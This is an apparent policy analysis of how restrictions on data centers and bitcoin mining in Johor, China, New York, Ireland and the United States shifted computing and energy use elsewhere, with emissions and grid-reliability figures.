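Johor began rejecting data center projects early in its boom. Between June and October 2024 it turned down about 30% of applications, mostly because operators had not shown they would use resources sustainably, according to AMRO. National planning guidelines followed in November and included buffer zones near homes. In December the government issued metrics for energy, carbon and water efficiency, and tied some of them to tax incentives. A change in electricity tariffs in July 2025 could raise data centers' bills by 10% to 14%.

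In November 2025 Johor stopped approving Tier 1 and Tier 2 data centers, which can use up to 50 million liters of water a day, according to The Star's *Malaysia’s data centre hub tightens approvals on water worries* (2025). Tier ratings normally describe how much backup equipment a site has, and large operators tend to build to higher tiers, so the ban may have stopped few of the biggest projects.

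The state's limits on treated water look more demanding. By late November 2026, Johor had approved 21 million liters a day for 19 data centers that had first asked for 73 million, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Only 21mil litres per day of treated water approved for data centres* (2026). The approved amount is about 1% of the state's production. Every application must now pass a technical evaluation before getting planning permission, and developers must show where new projects will get their electricity.

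Residents have pushed for some of the limits on data centers. Protests over a data center complex in southern Johor in early 2026 were the first of their kind in Malaysia. In July the federal government promised to approve projects only where there was enough power and water for the public and local industry, according to The Star's *Government to approve data centre projects* (2026).

Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim said in February 2026 that Malaysia had for nearly two years restricted new data centers unrelated to AI to protect the power grid and water supply, according to jssezmonitor, in *Malaysia is saying No the wrong types of Data Center*. This saves resources for the projects Malaysia values most, but it doesn't serve people who want a pause to slow AI, because it leaves room for AI computing.

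A jurisdiction that receives relocated data centers can tighten weak standards later. Standards in Johor began to rise within about three years of the first large projects, once the strain on water and power became hard to ignore. The earliest projects arrived before most of these rules existed, and the rules have not stopped growth since. Capacity under construction almost doubled in the first half of 2026, from 315 MW to 602 MW. Even with stricter vetting, the consultancy JLL expects Johor to reach 7,000 MW if developers finish everything they have planned.

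Tighter rules in Johor may now be pushing some developers to other countries. Nicholas Tuan, an analyst at the property firm Savills, told Reuters he was seeing more inquiries about Thailand, and Cushman & Wakefield reports that Thailand and Indonesia are absorbing overflow from established hubs. AMRO describes data center regulation in both countries as more fragmented than Malaysia's, with relatively limited sustainability requirements.

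## Bitcoin mining: China's 2021 ban and New York's 2022 freeze on self-powered mines

Bitcoin mining is probably the easiest kind of large-scale computing to move, so it gives a rough upper limit on displacement. Miners run machines that guess numbers, and the first to find a winning number receives newly issued bitcoins. Each machine is small and needs little besides electricity and an internet connection. Electricity is the main running cost, and no customer cares where the machine is. De Vries, Gallersdörfer and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Bitcoin’s carbon footprint*, estimated that 2.9 million machines were competing in May 2021 and drawing about 13 gigawatts (GW).

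Before 2021, some Chinese miners moved twice a year. *New data reveals timeline of China's bitcoin mining exodus* (Rauchs, 2021) reported that Sichuan's share of the country's mining rose from 14.9% to 61.1% during the 2020 rainy season, when its dams produce cheap power. The share of Xinjiang, which relies mainly on coal, fell from 55.1% to 9.6%.

Bitcoin's design also encourages displacement. The software adjusts the difficulty of the guesses so that one succeeds about every ten minutes, however many machines are running. If a government shuts down some miners, the others split the same reward and earn more per machine, which helps pay for expansion. In the oil model of Prest and colleagues, leakage reaches 100% when buyers ignore price. Bitcoin is close to that case because the network issues the same number of coins however much computing miners supply. If electricity costs about the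 same elsewhere, most of the mining that one country stops should eventually reappear in others.

### China's ban on the Cambridge map

On May 21, 2021, a committee of China's State Council promised to crack down on mining. Within a month, the four provinces that hosted about 90% of Chinese mining had issued strict orders against it.

The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance tracks where mining happens using data from mining pools, groups of miners who combine their computing power and share the rewards. The table combines figures from Rauchs's article with later ones from *Geographic shift* (Rauchs, 2021) and the Centre's *Bitcoin mining* (2022).

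| Share of world bitcoin mining | China | United States | Kazakhstan |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2019 | 75.5% | 4.1% | 1.4% |
| April 2021 | 46% | 16.8% | 8.2% |
| August 2021 | 0% | 35.4% | 18.1% |
| January 2022 | 21.1% | 37.8% | 13.2% |

The network's total computing power hit its low on June 27, 2021. By December 21 it had almost fully recovered, and in February 2022 it set a record. So although China had nearly half the world's mining, its ban kept the world total below its earlier level for only about six months.

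The displacement rate may still have been well below 100%, because the network would have kept growing without the ban. Neumueller (2023), in *Bitcoin electricity consumption*, describes a shortage of hosting space after the ban that left even new machines in warehouses. The United States was also gaining share long before the crackdown. Its computing power grew by two-thirds in the first half of 2021, then nearly tripled between June and the following January.

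Where miners moved depended on more than distance and spare energy. Russia's mining computing power fell by more than a third between August 2021 and January 2022, perhaps because its central bank wanted to outlaw mining, and Canada's barely grew. Georgia, Texas and Kentucky had more than half the US total. The Cambridge researchers suggest that cheap electricity, available hosting space and friendly legislation drew miners to those states.

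The map's weaknesses matter most just after the ban. It locates miners by the internet addresses they use to connect to their pools, and the participating pools cover only 32% to 38% of the network, according to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Methodology*. Miners can hide their location with a virtual private network or a proxy server in another country. The map showed Ireland and Germany each with more than 4% of world mining in August 2021, though the researchers know of no significant mines in either.

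China's recorded share then jumped from zero in August to 22.3% in September, too fast for miners to have built that many hidden sites. The Cambridge researchers think many miners had kept operating behind foreign proxies and later felt safe using local ones. But de Vries and colleagues found that the network had lost 45% of its computing power by early July, almost exactly the share that the pools had attributed to China. Most Chinese miners must therefore have switched off at first, and some probably restarted in secret over the summer. If so, the August figures overstate how much mining had moved abroad.

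Some of the miners who stayed used off-grid electricity to avoid detection, so the ban led to both relocation and off-grid power use, as a compute pause might. Four years later, mining was still common in China despite being illegal. Estimates in a Reuters report carried by GulfBase (2025) put the country's share of world mining at 14% to 20%. Miners were using surplus power in Xinjiang and other provinces, and a source at an equipment maker also cited local governments' overbuilding of data centers.

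### How much electricity use moved

Electricity records offer a check that does not depend on internet addresses. In *The Challenge of Regulating Dirty New Industries*, George, Han and Salvo (2026) compared China's four main mining provinces with its other provinces before and after the ban, and did the same for five American mining states. Monthly electricity use fell by 1,170 gigawatt-hours (GWh), or about 5%, in each Chinese mining province and rose by 416 GWh, or 2.4%, in each American mining state. Commercial and industrial customers accounted for all of the American increase.

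Trade data support the link between the two. After China's ban, US imports of mining machines rose 58% relative to similar electronics. The machines went mainly to states that already had large mines.

George and colleagues analyzed both countries together and found that the American increase offset 31% of China's fall in electricity use and 37% of its fall in fossil-fuel generation. Dividing their separate estimate for the United States by the one for China gives 44% for electricity (2,078 GWh divided by 4,679 GWh). These figures cover about two years after the ban.

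These estimates probably understate worldwide displacement because they count only the United States. Kazakhstan's energy minister attributed 1,000 to 1,200 MW of new demand to mining in 2021. Adding all of that would raise the combined estimate from 31% to between 42% and 44%. But Kazakhstan's demand had started rising months before the ban, so some of this mining would have come anyway.

The network's full recovery is consistent with displacement of a third to a half, because much of the new computing power came from more efficient machines, many of which miners would have bought without a ban. A government trying to limit total computing would have gained less from the ban than one trying to save electricity.

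### Did the ban make bitcoin dirtier?

De Vries and colleagues multiplied each country's share of mining by the carbon intensity of its electricity, with a finer breakdown for American states. They estimated that renewables fell from 41.6% of bitcoin's power in 2020 to 25.1% in August 2021, while natural gas roughly doubled to 30.8%. The carbon intensity of bitcoin's power rose 17%, from 478 to 558 grams of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour. Coal's share fell from 39% to 30%, de Vries told Fortune (2022), but coal power in Kazakhstan emits about 50% more than coal power in China.

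Cambridge's own estimate showed a smaller change. *A deep dive into Bitcoin's environmental impact* (Neumueller, 2022) put carbon intensity at 491 grams per kilowatt-hour in 2020, 532 in 2021 and 507 in January 2022, by which time China had reappeared on Cambridge's mining map. Compared with 2020, intensity was 8% higher in 2021, which includes several months before the ban, and 3% higher in January 2022. Neumueller's 2023 revision found that Cambridge had overestimated electricity use in 2021, which affects estimates of total emissions more than estimates of carbon per kilowatt-hour.

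Higher carbon intensity does not show that the ban increased emissions. China had between half and two-thirds of the network over the period that de Vries and colleagues compared. If relocation caused the whole 17% rise in carbon intensity, the mining that moved became roughly 25% to 35% more carbon-intensive. At that increase, the ban would have raised emissions only if more than about three-quarters of the stopped mining moved, and the electricity records suggest that much less did.

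De Vries and colleagues also used average emissions for each grid, though they acknowledge that a new load can have a different effect. When miners left Sichuan, its dams kept running and the electricity went to other customers. George and colleagues found that fossil generation fell after the ban even in Yunnan, which gets over 80% of its power from renewables, and they saw no sign of a fall in renewable output. Miners in hydropower provinces had apparently been causing coal plants to run more, so their departure helped the climate more than grid averages suggest.

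American mines similarly relied on fossil fuels. Old coal plants in the mining states ran 1.8 more hours a day after the ban, while newer coal plants and gas plants did not increase their output. But fossil generation fell much more in China than it rose in the United States. The ban probably reduced emissions over its first two years, though by less than China's own figures suggest.

Bitcoin's power supply appears to have become cleaner since then. A 2025 survey described by the University of Cambridge found that companies with 48% of world mining got 52.4% of their electricity from renewables and nuclear and only 8.9% from coal. Its estimates of total electricity use and emissions imply about 290 grams of emissions per kilowatt-hour, far below the 2020 level. Illegal miners in China probably did not answer the survey, so the true figure may be higher.

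### Kazakhstan runs short of power

Kazakhstan had cheap coal power and a border with Xinjiang, but little spare capacity. Its electricity demand normally grew by 1% to 2% a year. In 2021 it grew by about 8%, according to CoinDesk's *Kazakhstan’s Crypto Miners Face New Regulations After Contributing to Power Shortages* (2021). Almaty, the largest city, suffered a total blackout in July, and by September the grid operator was cutting off some miners. QazaqGreen's *Mining Gambit* (2022) reports that the operator attributed the shortages to frequent breakdowns at power plants as well as to mining.

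Kazakhstan's government had already passed a tax on mining, which took effect in January 2022. The rate was 1 tenge, or about 0.23 US cents, per kilowatt-hour (PwC's *A tax on digital mining has been introduced in Kazakhstan* (2021)). That is less than 5% of the 5 cents that Cambridge assumes miners typically pay for power, so the tax alone would not have driven many miners away.

Losing access to the grid was a bigger problem for the miners. The grid operator canceled all planned supply to them for the last week of January, according to CoinDesk's *Kazakh Crypto Miners Cut Off From Electricity Supply Until End of January* (2022). bne IntelliNews' *How cryptocurrency mining froze a Kazakh city* describes how, after further blackouts and deadly political unrest, the government restricted miners' access more permanently and they gradually began to leave. Kazakhstan began restricting its new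 arrivals within months, much sooner than Johor did, because mining strained its grid almost immediately.

### New York's freeze on self-powered mines

New York restricted only one power source for mining. Some miners there had revived old fossil-fuel plants and connected their machines directly to them. According to de Vries and colleagues, environmentalists warned that the state had 30 plants that miners could revive this way.

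New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed a two-year freeze on November 22, 2022, the first such law in any state (Beattie, 2022). It stopped the state's environmental agency from issuing new air permits to power plants that burn carbon-based fuel and supply behind-the-meter electricity to proof-of-work mines, the type that produce bitcoin. The law also restricted permit renewals and ordered a study of mining's environmental impact. Mines that bought power from the grid or got it directly from hydropower could keep operating and expand. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, the freeze also didn't affect plants whose permits did not come up for review during the two years.

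New York's 2022 freeze applied to self-powered mines, which a pause on grid connections would leave alone. The state used environmental permits to impose the freeze, as it did again for its 2026 data center order.

Greenidge Generation, the plant that prompted the freeze, kept running throughout. It is a former coal plant on Seneca Lake that its owner converted to natural gas by 2016 and later used for Bitcoin mining. The state refused to renew its air permit on June 30, 2022, almost five months before the freeze became law. It based its refusal on New York's 2019 climate law, so the dispute would have happened without the freeze.

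Greenidge appealed and was allowed to operate in the meantime. The state upheld its refusal in May 2024, and Greenidge sued that August. In November 2024 a state court ruled that the agency could deny permits under the climate law and that the plant's emissions were inconsistent with that law. But the judge sent the case back so that Greenidge could argue that its operation was justified despite those emissions. Earthjustice, which represented opponents of the plant, called this a precedent-setting win, while The Energy Mag's *Greenidge Renews Air Permit for New York Bitcoin Mine* (2025) described the denial as overturned. The two-year freeze also expired in November 2024.

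A settlement in November 2025 gave Greenidge a new five-year permit. It requires the company to cut its permitted greenhouse gas emissions by 44% by 2030 and its actual emissions by 25%, according to the Rochester Beacon's *DEC signs agreement with Greenidge, ends legal battle* (2025). The cut in actual emissions matters more, because a plant running below its limit could meet much of the other requirement without burning less gas. Opponents objected that the plant would keep polluting for at least five more years. Three years of legal pressure led to emissions limits but did not close or move the plant.

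There is little evidence on whether the freeze sent miners to other states. New York had 9.8% of American mining in December 2021, but that is Cambridge's only state-by-state snapshot, and it predates the law by almost a year. Existing miners had little reason to leave, since they could still use grid power and the law mostly restricted new or expanding plants. Any displacement would mostly have been companies building new mines in Texas or Georgia instead of New York.

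Even without the law, companies might have revived few of the 30 plants. Mining became much less profitable in 2022, and Neumueller reports that miners were retiring older machines by September.

### Why AI data centers are harder to move

AI computing is more mobile than mining in one respect. George and colleagues point out that a cloud company can send work to a data center in another country without moving any machines. AI chips also have more uses than bitcoin machines, so a rule that restricts one use may lead owners to switch to another. When the cryptocurrency Ethereum stopped rewarding computation in September 2022, miners switched their graphics chips to mining other coins. The researchers roughly estimate that this offset about 30% of the drop in Ethereum mining.

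But the rerouted work needs a data center with spare chips, and new AI capacity is less mobile than a mine in several ways:

- Many miners keep their machines in containers that they can quickly load onto trucks. AI data centers depend on advanced cooling and fiber connections that stay with the site.
- Mining machines work independently, so a company can spread them over many small sites, which is impractical for a large AI training run.
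- Electricity dominates a mine's running costs, so a small difference in price can justify a move. AI chips and buildings cost so much that cheaper power makes less difference.
- A miner who loses power for a week loses a week's income. An AI company may also lose customers, so it has more reason to avoid places like Kazakhstan with unreliable grids.
- Miners can sell their work anonymously to a global network, which helped some of them operate illegally in China. AI companies have lenders, customers and chip suppliers who know who they are, and export controls limit where they can take the most advanced chips.

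## Ireland: limits on Dublin's grid and data centers powered by gas

From late 2021 Ireland restricted new data center connections to the electricity grid, especially in Dublin, but developers could still apply to join the gas network and run their own generators. This was roughly the opposite of New York's freeze on self-powered bitcoin mines.

Data centers used 23% of Ireland's metered electricity in 2025, up from 5% in 2015, according to the Central Statistics Office (CSO). Urban households used 18%. Data centers' consumption grew 10% in 2025, to 7,663 GWh, while all other customers' grew 2%. Data centers account for about three-quarters of the growth in Irish electricity use since 2015.

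EirGrid, which runs the high-voltage network, forecasts that contracted demand alone will raise data centers' share to 31% by 2034, according to the Commission for Regulation of Utilities (CRU), the energy regulator. The Irish Times' *New data centres designed for AI* (2026) reports a later projection of about 35% by 2035.

### The 2021 criteria and Dublin

In November 2021, the regulator set new criteria for data center connections, acting on EirGrid's advice about network constraints and security of supply, according to a ministerial answer published by Ireland's parliament (Oireachtas, 2024). The grid operators had to consider whether a site was in a constrained area, where the network has little room for more demand. They also had to consider whether the data center could generate its own electricity, supply power to the grid and cut its consumption when asked, according to The Irish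 Times' *EirGrid halts talks with potential data centres over electricity curbs*.

The location test mattered most in Dublin, which has 97% of the country's data centers, according to the law firm Matheson's briefing *Large Energy Users Connection Policy Decision* (2026). EirGrid began telling operators that it would connect no new sites in the Dublin area until at least 2028, RTÉ's *Data centre operators getting to grips with EirGrid's Dublin connection moratorium* reported. The head of IDA Ireland, the state agency that works to attract foreign investors, then intervened, and EirGrid agreed to assess Dublin applications case by case, according to Business Post's *Eirgrid U-turn on data centres after IDA chief intervenes*. But RTÉ's *No new data centres for the capital for the foreseeable future* reported that EirGrid had confirmed it would connect no new data centers in Dublin and would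 consider applications case by case only elsewhere in the country.

EirGrid maintained that any applicant who met the criteria could proceed. The trade body Digital Infrastructure Ireland called the result a "four-year de facto moratorium", according to the Irish Examiner article *Data centres must get at least 80% of their energy from renewables*.

Even so, data centers' electricity use rose 91% between 2021 and 2025, presumably because sites with existing contracts kept filling up. The annual increase fell from 1,261 GWh in 2022 to 690 GWh in 2025, as one would expect if a limit on new connections meant that approved projects were gradually running out. The CSO counts metered electricity, so its figures may miss power that sites generate themselves.

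### Applications for gas

Data center operators were asking for gas to run their own generators because they could not connect to the electricity grid, according to the Irish Examiner's *Data centre demands for gas connections 'could damage Ireland's emissions targets'*. The Currency's *Gassed up* also reports that several operators switched to on-site gas because of the 2021 criteria.

The timing fits this explanation only in part. Requests for gas connections rose every year from 2019 to 2021, but the criteria came only in the last weeks of 2021. The Dublin grid was already short of capacity by then. Under EirGrid's 2020 policy, on-site generation was voluntary but could strengthen an application in a constrained area, according to a comparison by the law firm Philip Lee. Some developers may therefore have wanted gas to help them win a grid connection, and the 2021 criteria gave them more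 reason to.

The table shows figures from Gas Networks Ireland (GNI), the gas network operator, as reported in the Oireachtas (2023) record for November 2023, the Oireachtas' *Data Centres* (2024), and The Irish Times' *15 data centres awaiting decision on gas network connection* (2025).

| Date | Data centers with gas contracts | Already connected | Inquiring or waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | 11 (2,100 MW) | Not given | 19 (8,104 MW) |
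| February 2024 | 11 (2,100 MW) | 5 (1,379 MW) | 20 (8,787 MW) |
| June 2025 | 11 | 7 | 15 |

These megawatts measure gas use at the peak hour. A generator turns only about half of that energy into electricity, so the 11 contracts would support around 1,000 MW of electrical output.

Very few of these sites were running mainly on gas. In March 2023, one data center was using gas "in island mode" while it waited for its grid connection, and eight of the 11 with contracts might do the same, according to another answer from the Oireachtas (2023). By February 2024, fewer than three were using any gas. GNI does not record whether its customers are also connected to the electricity grid, so there is no official count of off-grid sites.

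Irish Examiner's *Gas Networks Ireland will connect 11 data centres to gas grid* describes all 11 as islanded, meaning not connected to the electricity grid. The government expected most of the sites seeking gas to also have electricity grid connections. Both could be partly right, since a site can run off-grid for years before it is connected.

Forecast gas use also suggests that most sites would not burn gas around the clock. The Currency reports that data centers' annual gas demand would rise from 477 GWh to 2,608 GWh by 2032. That is about 14% of the 18,400 GWh that the 11 contracted sites would burn if they used their full capacity all year. Some data centers have flexible grid connections, under which the grid operator can tell them to cut their draw for an estimated 500 hours a year. A site that ran its generators only in those hours would use about 6% of its maximum gas supply. The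 14% forecast would fit a mixture of backup generation and longer running, although sites that fill slowly would also lower the figure.

### The objection to leaving the grid

In July 2022 the government said that islanded data centers powered mainly by on-site fossil fuels would not be in line with national policy. Developers who want gas must comply with that statement, according to a May 2024 answer from the Oireachtas (2024). GNI stopped signing new contracts while it worked out with the regulator what the statement meant for gas connections. GNI said it was "contractually obligated" to connect the 11 sites that already had contracts.

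The climate objection to off-grid gas plants is that they have to burn gas even on the windiest days, while a data center on the grid gets cleaner electricity as Ireland builds more wind farms. Ireland also has legally binding carbon budgets, so extra emissions from data centers leave less of the budget for everyone else.

The other objection is that an off-grid data center would draw on the same gas network as Ireland's power stations. Ireland relies on those stations on cold, still days, when homes also need the most gas for heating and the data center would be using gas too. A shortage of gas can become a shortage of electricity, so h_s (the relative harm of self-powered capacity) would be above zero in Ireland even for grid strain.

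By August 2025, GNI had 17 pending applications from very large users, which the regulator expects to be either data centers or power stations, according to Philip Lee's *CRU Proposed Direction on Interruptible Gas Connections* (2026). Together they wanted 5,466 MW of gas, about what six large power stations use at their peak. GNI estimates that the network could supply all of them on an average winter peak day, but that in a one-in-50-year cold spell it could fall 9% short by 2033, or 18% on more cautious assumptions.

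Refusing these applicants is legally difficult because the Gas Act requires GNI to give customers access to the network. GNI can't turn them away on the grounds that capacity might run short in future. GNI itself challenged the government's restriction, according to the Business Post's *Lift block on data centres, Gas Networks Ireland urges*. Meanwhile, applicants waited, some for up to three years.

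In June 2026 the regulator considered and rejected a moratorium on gas connections for very large users, because it would also stop flexible gas power stations that the electricity grid needs and would probably deter foreign investment. It instead proposed interruptible connections, which Gas Networks Ireland could cut back when the network nears its limit. Most customers would get their full supply on most days. The rule would cover new users above 50 MW, except power plants that sell into the wholesale electricity market. The regulator considers the measure necessary until the gas network is reinforced (CRU, 2026).

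An interruptible gas supply would make it riskier to leave the electricity grid. An off-grid data center that lost its gas would have to run on stored fuel, shut down or send its work elsewhere. The regulator had not decided by September, according to the Irish Examiner's *Proposed change to way data centres pay for gas*.

### Generation as a condition of joining the grid

The regulator replaced the 2021 criteria on December 12, 2025. The new policy lets data centers connect to the grid if they provide enough generation or storage to match the capacity they request. Matheson lists the requirements by size in megavolt-amperes (MVA). One MVA is roughly one megawatt.

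| Requested grid capacity | What the developer must provide |
|---|---|
| Under 1 MVA | Nothing under this policy |
| 1 to under 10 MVA | On-site generation behind the meter that covers the full capacity |
| 10 MVA or more | Separately metered generation or storage that covers the full capacity, on site or electrically close by, and sells into the wholesale market |

The operators count only the part of a plant's capacity that they expect to be available when needed. If they counted 85%, a 100 MVA data center would need a plant of about 118 MVA. A large site can't start drawing power, or increase its draw to the full amount, until the matching plant or storage is ready. This equipment is separate from any backup generators the data center needs.

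A large data center under this policy still normally gets its electricity from the grid. Its power plant competes in the market, so it should run mostly when prices are high, often because there is little wind. Other customers can use its output in a shortage. An off-grid plant has to run whenever the computers do and can't supply anyone else. A developer who builds storage may not need to burn gas.

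The operators can also enforce the rules through the grid connection, by reducing the capacity a data center may draw or making its supply interruptible if it fails to meet its obligations. The policy repeats that islanded sites conflict with national policy, but adds no specific requirements for data centers applying for gas.

Smaller data centers come closer to powering themselves, because their generators are behind the meter and must be able to run for unlimited hours, except during maintenance. The regulator acknowledges that requiring generation may increase demand for gas. Grid-connected data centers could therefore use some of the gas that the government wanted to prevent off-grid sites from using.

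To limit emissions, the policy requires all but the smallest data centers to match at least 80% of their annual electricity use with new renewable generation in Ireland. Projects that have received state support contracts don't count. Developers can build the wind or solar farms themselves or sign contracts to buy the output. They have six years after a site is connected to comply fully.

### Objections to the new policy

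Environmental groups think these conditions are too weak. Friends of the Irish Environment, Friends of the Earth Ireland and ClientEarth argue that the policy breaches Irish climate law and would lock in dependence on fossil fuels. In April 2026, the High Court allowed their challenge to go ahead, according to The Irish Times' *Environmental groups granted leave to challenge data centre policy* (2026).

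The six-year allowance could matter more than the 20% of electricity exempt from the renewable requirement. If a data center ran at a steady load for 15 years, bought no new renewable power for the first six, and met the 80% requirement exactly after that, renewables would match only 48% of its total use. Matt O'Neill of the Institute of International and European Affairs told The Irish Times (2026) that the 80% target was a step change, but conceded that the six years could involve a lot of fossil fuel.

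The regulator denies breaking the law. Its lawyers told the High Court in November that its main role is to keep the electricity supply secure, according to The Irish Times' *Utilities regulator denies that it breached climate legislation with data centre framework* (2026).

Industry has complained about cost and practicality. During the consultation, Digital Infrastructure Ireland objected to a definition of flexibility under which a data center might have to cut or shift nearly all its demand for at least four hours a day, on most business days, for months. It said data centers could not meet customers' requirements under those terms. The final policy imposes no separate mandatory cuts on sites that meet the generation requirement. Digital Infrastructure Ireland welcomed it, as did Wind Energy Ireland, whose members gain new customers under the policy.

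Matheson notes that data centers' power plants can still bid only for one-year contracts in the market that pays plants to be available, while other new plants can usually get ten-year contracts. The shorter contracts make the required plants harder to finance. Zara West of the law firm Pinsent Masons (2026) says the court case adds to the uncertainty for developers.

### Did investment go elsewhere?

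There is little direct evidence that the restrictions sent particular projects abroad, and demand for sites in Ireland remained high. A survey by the electricity and gas network operators found that data centers might want about 5,800 MW beyond what they had already contracted, according to The Irish Times' *New data centres may need additional electricity supply* (2025). That is close to Ireland's peak electricity demand. Peter Lantry, who runs Equinix in Ireland, said in June 2025 that companies wanted more space than was available.

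These figures suggest that many developers were still waiting, but they do not rule out displacement. Large technology companies build in many countries, and a company that still wants a site in Dublin may have added capacity elsewhere in the meantime. Some of the 5,800 MW would probably never be built even if the grid could supply it.

Data centers had not spread far within Ireland either. Nearly all of them were still in Dublin four years after the regulator told operators to take grid constraints into account. This is partly because some projects were approved before the restrictions, and developers outside Dublin still had to meet the other criteria.

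The new policy may do more to move projects out of Dublin. Grid operators must now assess each location individually rather than rely on broad regions, but their first assessment found all of Dublin constrained, according to Mason Hayes & Curran's *New data centre connection rules*. In January 2026 the government announced a plan to put very large electricity users near renewable generation, including in "green energy parks", especially from 2030. If a data center moved from Dublin to one of these parks and used wind power that the grid could not otherwise carry to customers, its emissions would probably be lower than at the original site, which would put the relative harm of relocated capacity, h_m, below 1.

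## Why American data centers are building their own gas plants

American developers began planning their own gas plants before any state paused data centers. *Bypassing the Grid*, a February 2026 report by the market research firm Cleanview, identified 46 data centers, with a combined capacity of 56 GW, that planned to generate their own power behind the meter. Developers had announced 90% of that capacity in 2025. New York's permit order came in July 2026 and the Texas connection pause in August.

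Other counts also grew quickly before those orders. In January, Global Energy Monitor, a nonprofit that tracks power projects, found that the United States had 252 GW of gas plants in development, more than a third of which would power data centers on site (Martos, 2026, *Betting big on data centers, U.S. now leads world*). By midyear, the data center portion had nearly doubled to 189 GW (Martos, 2026, *U.S. gas power proposals tied to data centers nearly double*).

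Growth did not obviously speed up after the state pauses. Cleanview's total rose by 34 GW between February and June, to about 90 GW. Thomas's *Data Center Developers Have Announced More Than 100 GW* (2026) reports that it passed 100 GW in October, while Newsroom America's *Data center developers plan more than 100 off-grid gas plants* (2026) gives an October figure of over 115 GW. The increase over those four months was therefore 10 to 25 GW. A plant takes months to plan, so some effects of the pauses may not have appeared yet.

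Ohio may be an exception. In June it had more behind-the-meter capacity under construction than any other state, mostly at two projects near Columbus totaling 736 MW. AEP Ohio, the local utility, had refused new data center connections until July 2025. But it was short of transmission capacity, so the developers would probably have faced a long wait even without a formal moratorium.

### Paying more to start sooner

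A large data center can wait up to seven years for a grid connection, according to Cleanview. Meanwhile the developer earns nothing from the site. Michael Thomas, who runs Cleanview, estimates that an AI data center brings in $10 billion to $12 billion a year for each gigawatt.

A power plant is cheap by comparison. Martos uses construction costs of $1,375 per kilowatt for simple gas turbines and $2,000 for the most efficient gas plants, or about $1.4 billion to $2 billion per gigawatt. By Thomas's figures, a data center takes in that much in six to ten weeks. This comparison uses revenue rather than profit, and it leaves out fuel, spare generators and the above-average prices that developers in a hurry pay. But on-site power could still be worth building at several times the cost if it let the data center open two or three years sooner.

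The revenue figure overstates the loss from waiting when a company can install the same chips at another site, because the company then loses only the difference in revenue between the two sites. On-site power should therefore be most attractive to companies with more chips on order than their sites can power.

Elon Musk's company xAI showed rivals how much time they could save by generating their own power. In 2024 it opened a data center in Memphis within months by running it on dozens of portable gas generators, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Silicon Valley is building a shadow power grid for data centers* (2026). Kevin Pratt of Pacifico Energy, which is developing a huge off-grid site in West Texas, told the newspaper that customers were coming to Pacifico because utilities could not give them enough power.

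Most developers choose gas, even when their press releases mention renewables. Cleanview found that about 75% of the generating equipment it could identify ran on gas, and that almost no developers planned to build renewables in the short term. Solar and wind output varies, which is hard to manage without a grid to fall back on. Solar and wind farms also need space. For a Meta data center in El Paso, the local utility said solar panels and batteries would require thousands of acres that were not available next to the site.

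Gas supply and state rules also influence where these plants go. Five states account for 83% of the proposed behind-the-meter capacity, according to Thomas's *Bypassing the Grid*, the June 2026 edition of Cleanview's report. Texas is far ahead of the rest, and the leading states tend to be near gas fields and to approve projects quickly.

### Engines, truck-mounted turbines and converted jet engines

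Utilities that want steady power from gas usually buy a combined-cycle plant, which uses the hot exhaust from a gas turbine to make steam for a second turbine. These plants are now hard to get. Manufacturers took orders for 51 GW of gas turbines in 2025, the most since 2000, according to S&P Global's *Data center loads drive gas turbine orders to highest level since 2000* (2026). Annual orders had not exceeded 11 GW for years before the boom. Some manufacturers now quote waits of five to seven years, as long as the wait for a grid connection.

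So developers buy whatever they can get sooner. Some use gas generators on truck trailers, refurbished industrial turbines, or aeroderivative turbines, which manufacturers adapt from aircraft engines. One developer placed a $1.25 billion order with Boom Supersonic, an aircraft company that had never sold a power generator. Others use reciprocating engines, which have pistons like a car's engine. Martos found that planned engine capacity for data centers more than tripled in the first half of 2026, to 45 GW. The El Paso project would link 813 small generators.

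Most of these machines burn more fuel per megawatt-hour of electricity than a combined-cycle plant. Burning natural gas emits about 180 kilograms of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour of heat. Dividing that by a machine's efficiency, the share of heat it turns into electricity, gives its emissions per megawatt-hour of electricity. The efficiencies in the table are typical for equipment running near full load.

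| Equipment | Efficiency | Carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour |
|---|---|---|
| Combined-cycle plant | 50–55% | 330–360 kg |
| Gas fuel cells | 45–55% | 330–400 kg |
| Reciprocating engines | 38–43% | 420–470 kg |
| Simple-cycle turbines, including aeroderivative and mobile units | 30–40% | 450–600 kg |

The average megawatt-hour on the American grid emits roughly 340 kilograms of carbon dioxide. If on-site plants average 480, then h_s, the relative harm of self-powered capacity, is about 1.4 for carbon. As with bitcoin mining, it is better to compare on-site plants with the grid plants that would otherwise run more to meet the new demand. If those are efficient gas plants, h_s stays near 1.4, but if they are old coal plants, it falls below 1. The table leaves out methane that escapes unburned, which is a particular problem with engines.

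Unlike carbon emissions, which do the same damage wherever they are released, the fine particles, nitrogen oxides and formaldehyde from gas plants do most of their damage nearby. The amounts depend heavily on whether the exhaust is treated, for example by selective catalytic reduction. On-site plants can be close to homes. In Virginia, Vantage Data Centers has run a site entirely on eight gas turbines since September 2025, with some residents only a few hundred feet away, according to Cleanview's *Data Center Developers Want to Build Their Own Power Plants*.

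### Spare generators in place of a grid

A grid draws on hundreds of power plants, so customers rarely notice when one fails. An off-grid data center needs its own spare generators. Suppose a site needs ten generators to run at full power, and each works 95% of the time, independently of the others.

| Generators installed | Time with at least ten working | Hours short of full power per year |
|---|---|---|
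| 10 | 60% | 3,500 |
| 12 | 98% | 171 |
| 14 | 99.96% | 4 |

This site needs 40% more capacity than it uses, and operators who promise customers near-perfect service might want more. A site with a single large turbine would have to double its capacity to keep running through one breakdown. The need for spares is another reason to buy many small machines, even inefficient ones.

Spare gas generators don't help when something stops all of them at once. In July 2026 the gas turbines at an off-grid data center in Virginia went down for 24 hours, according to Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers* (2026). The site switched to diesel generators while smoke from Canadian wildfires was already making the air unhealthy. A break in the gas supply would also stop all the gas generators at any site without stored fuel.

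Jigar Shah, an energy investor who helped manage federal energy lending under President Biden, doubts that developers have worked out how to keep these plants running around the clock. Developers reply that backup generators will cover the gaps. Many also plan to join the grid later, which would solve the problem. xAI's first Memphis site started off-grid and now has a grid connection, and Vantage plans to get one in Virginia. Axios cites a count by the risk analysis firm Occam Edge in which only 12 projects, totaling 10.6 GW, had on-site power as their main supply in July. So most projects that trackers call behind-the-meter are not permanently off-grid.

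An analyst at the energy research firm BloombergNEF warned of "fossil fuel lock-in", meaning that developers may keep burning gas after they connect to the grid because they have already paid for the plant. They may instead keep it as backup and run it far less.

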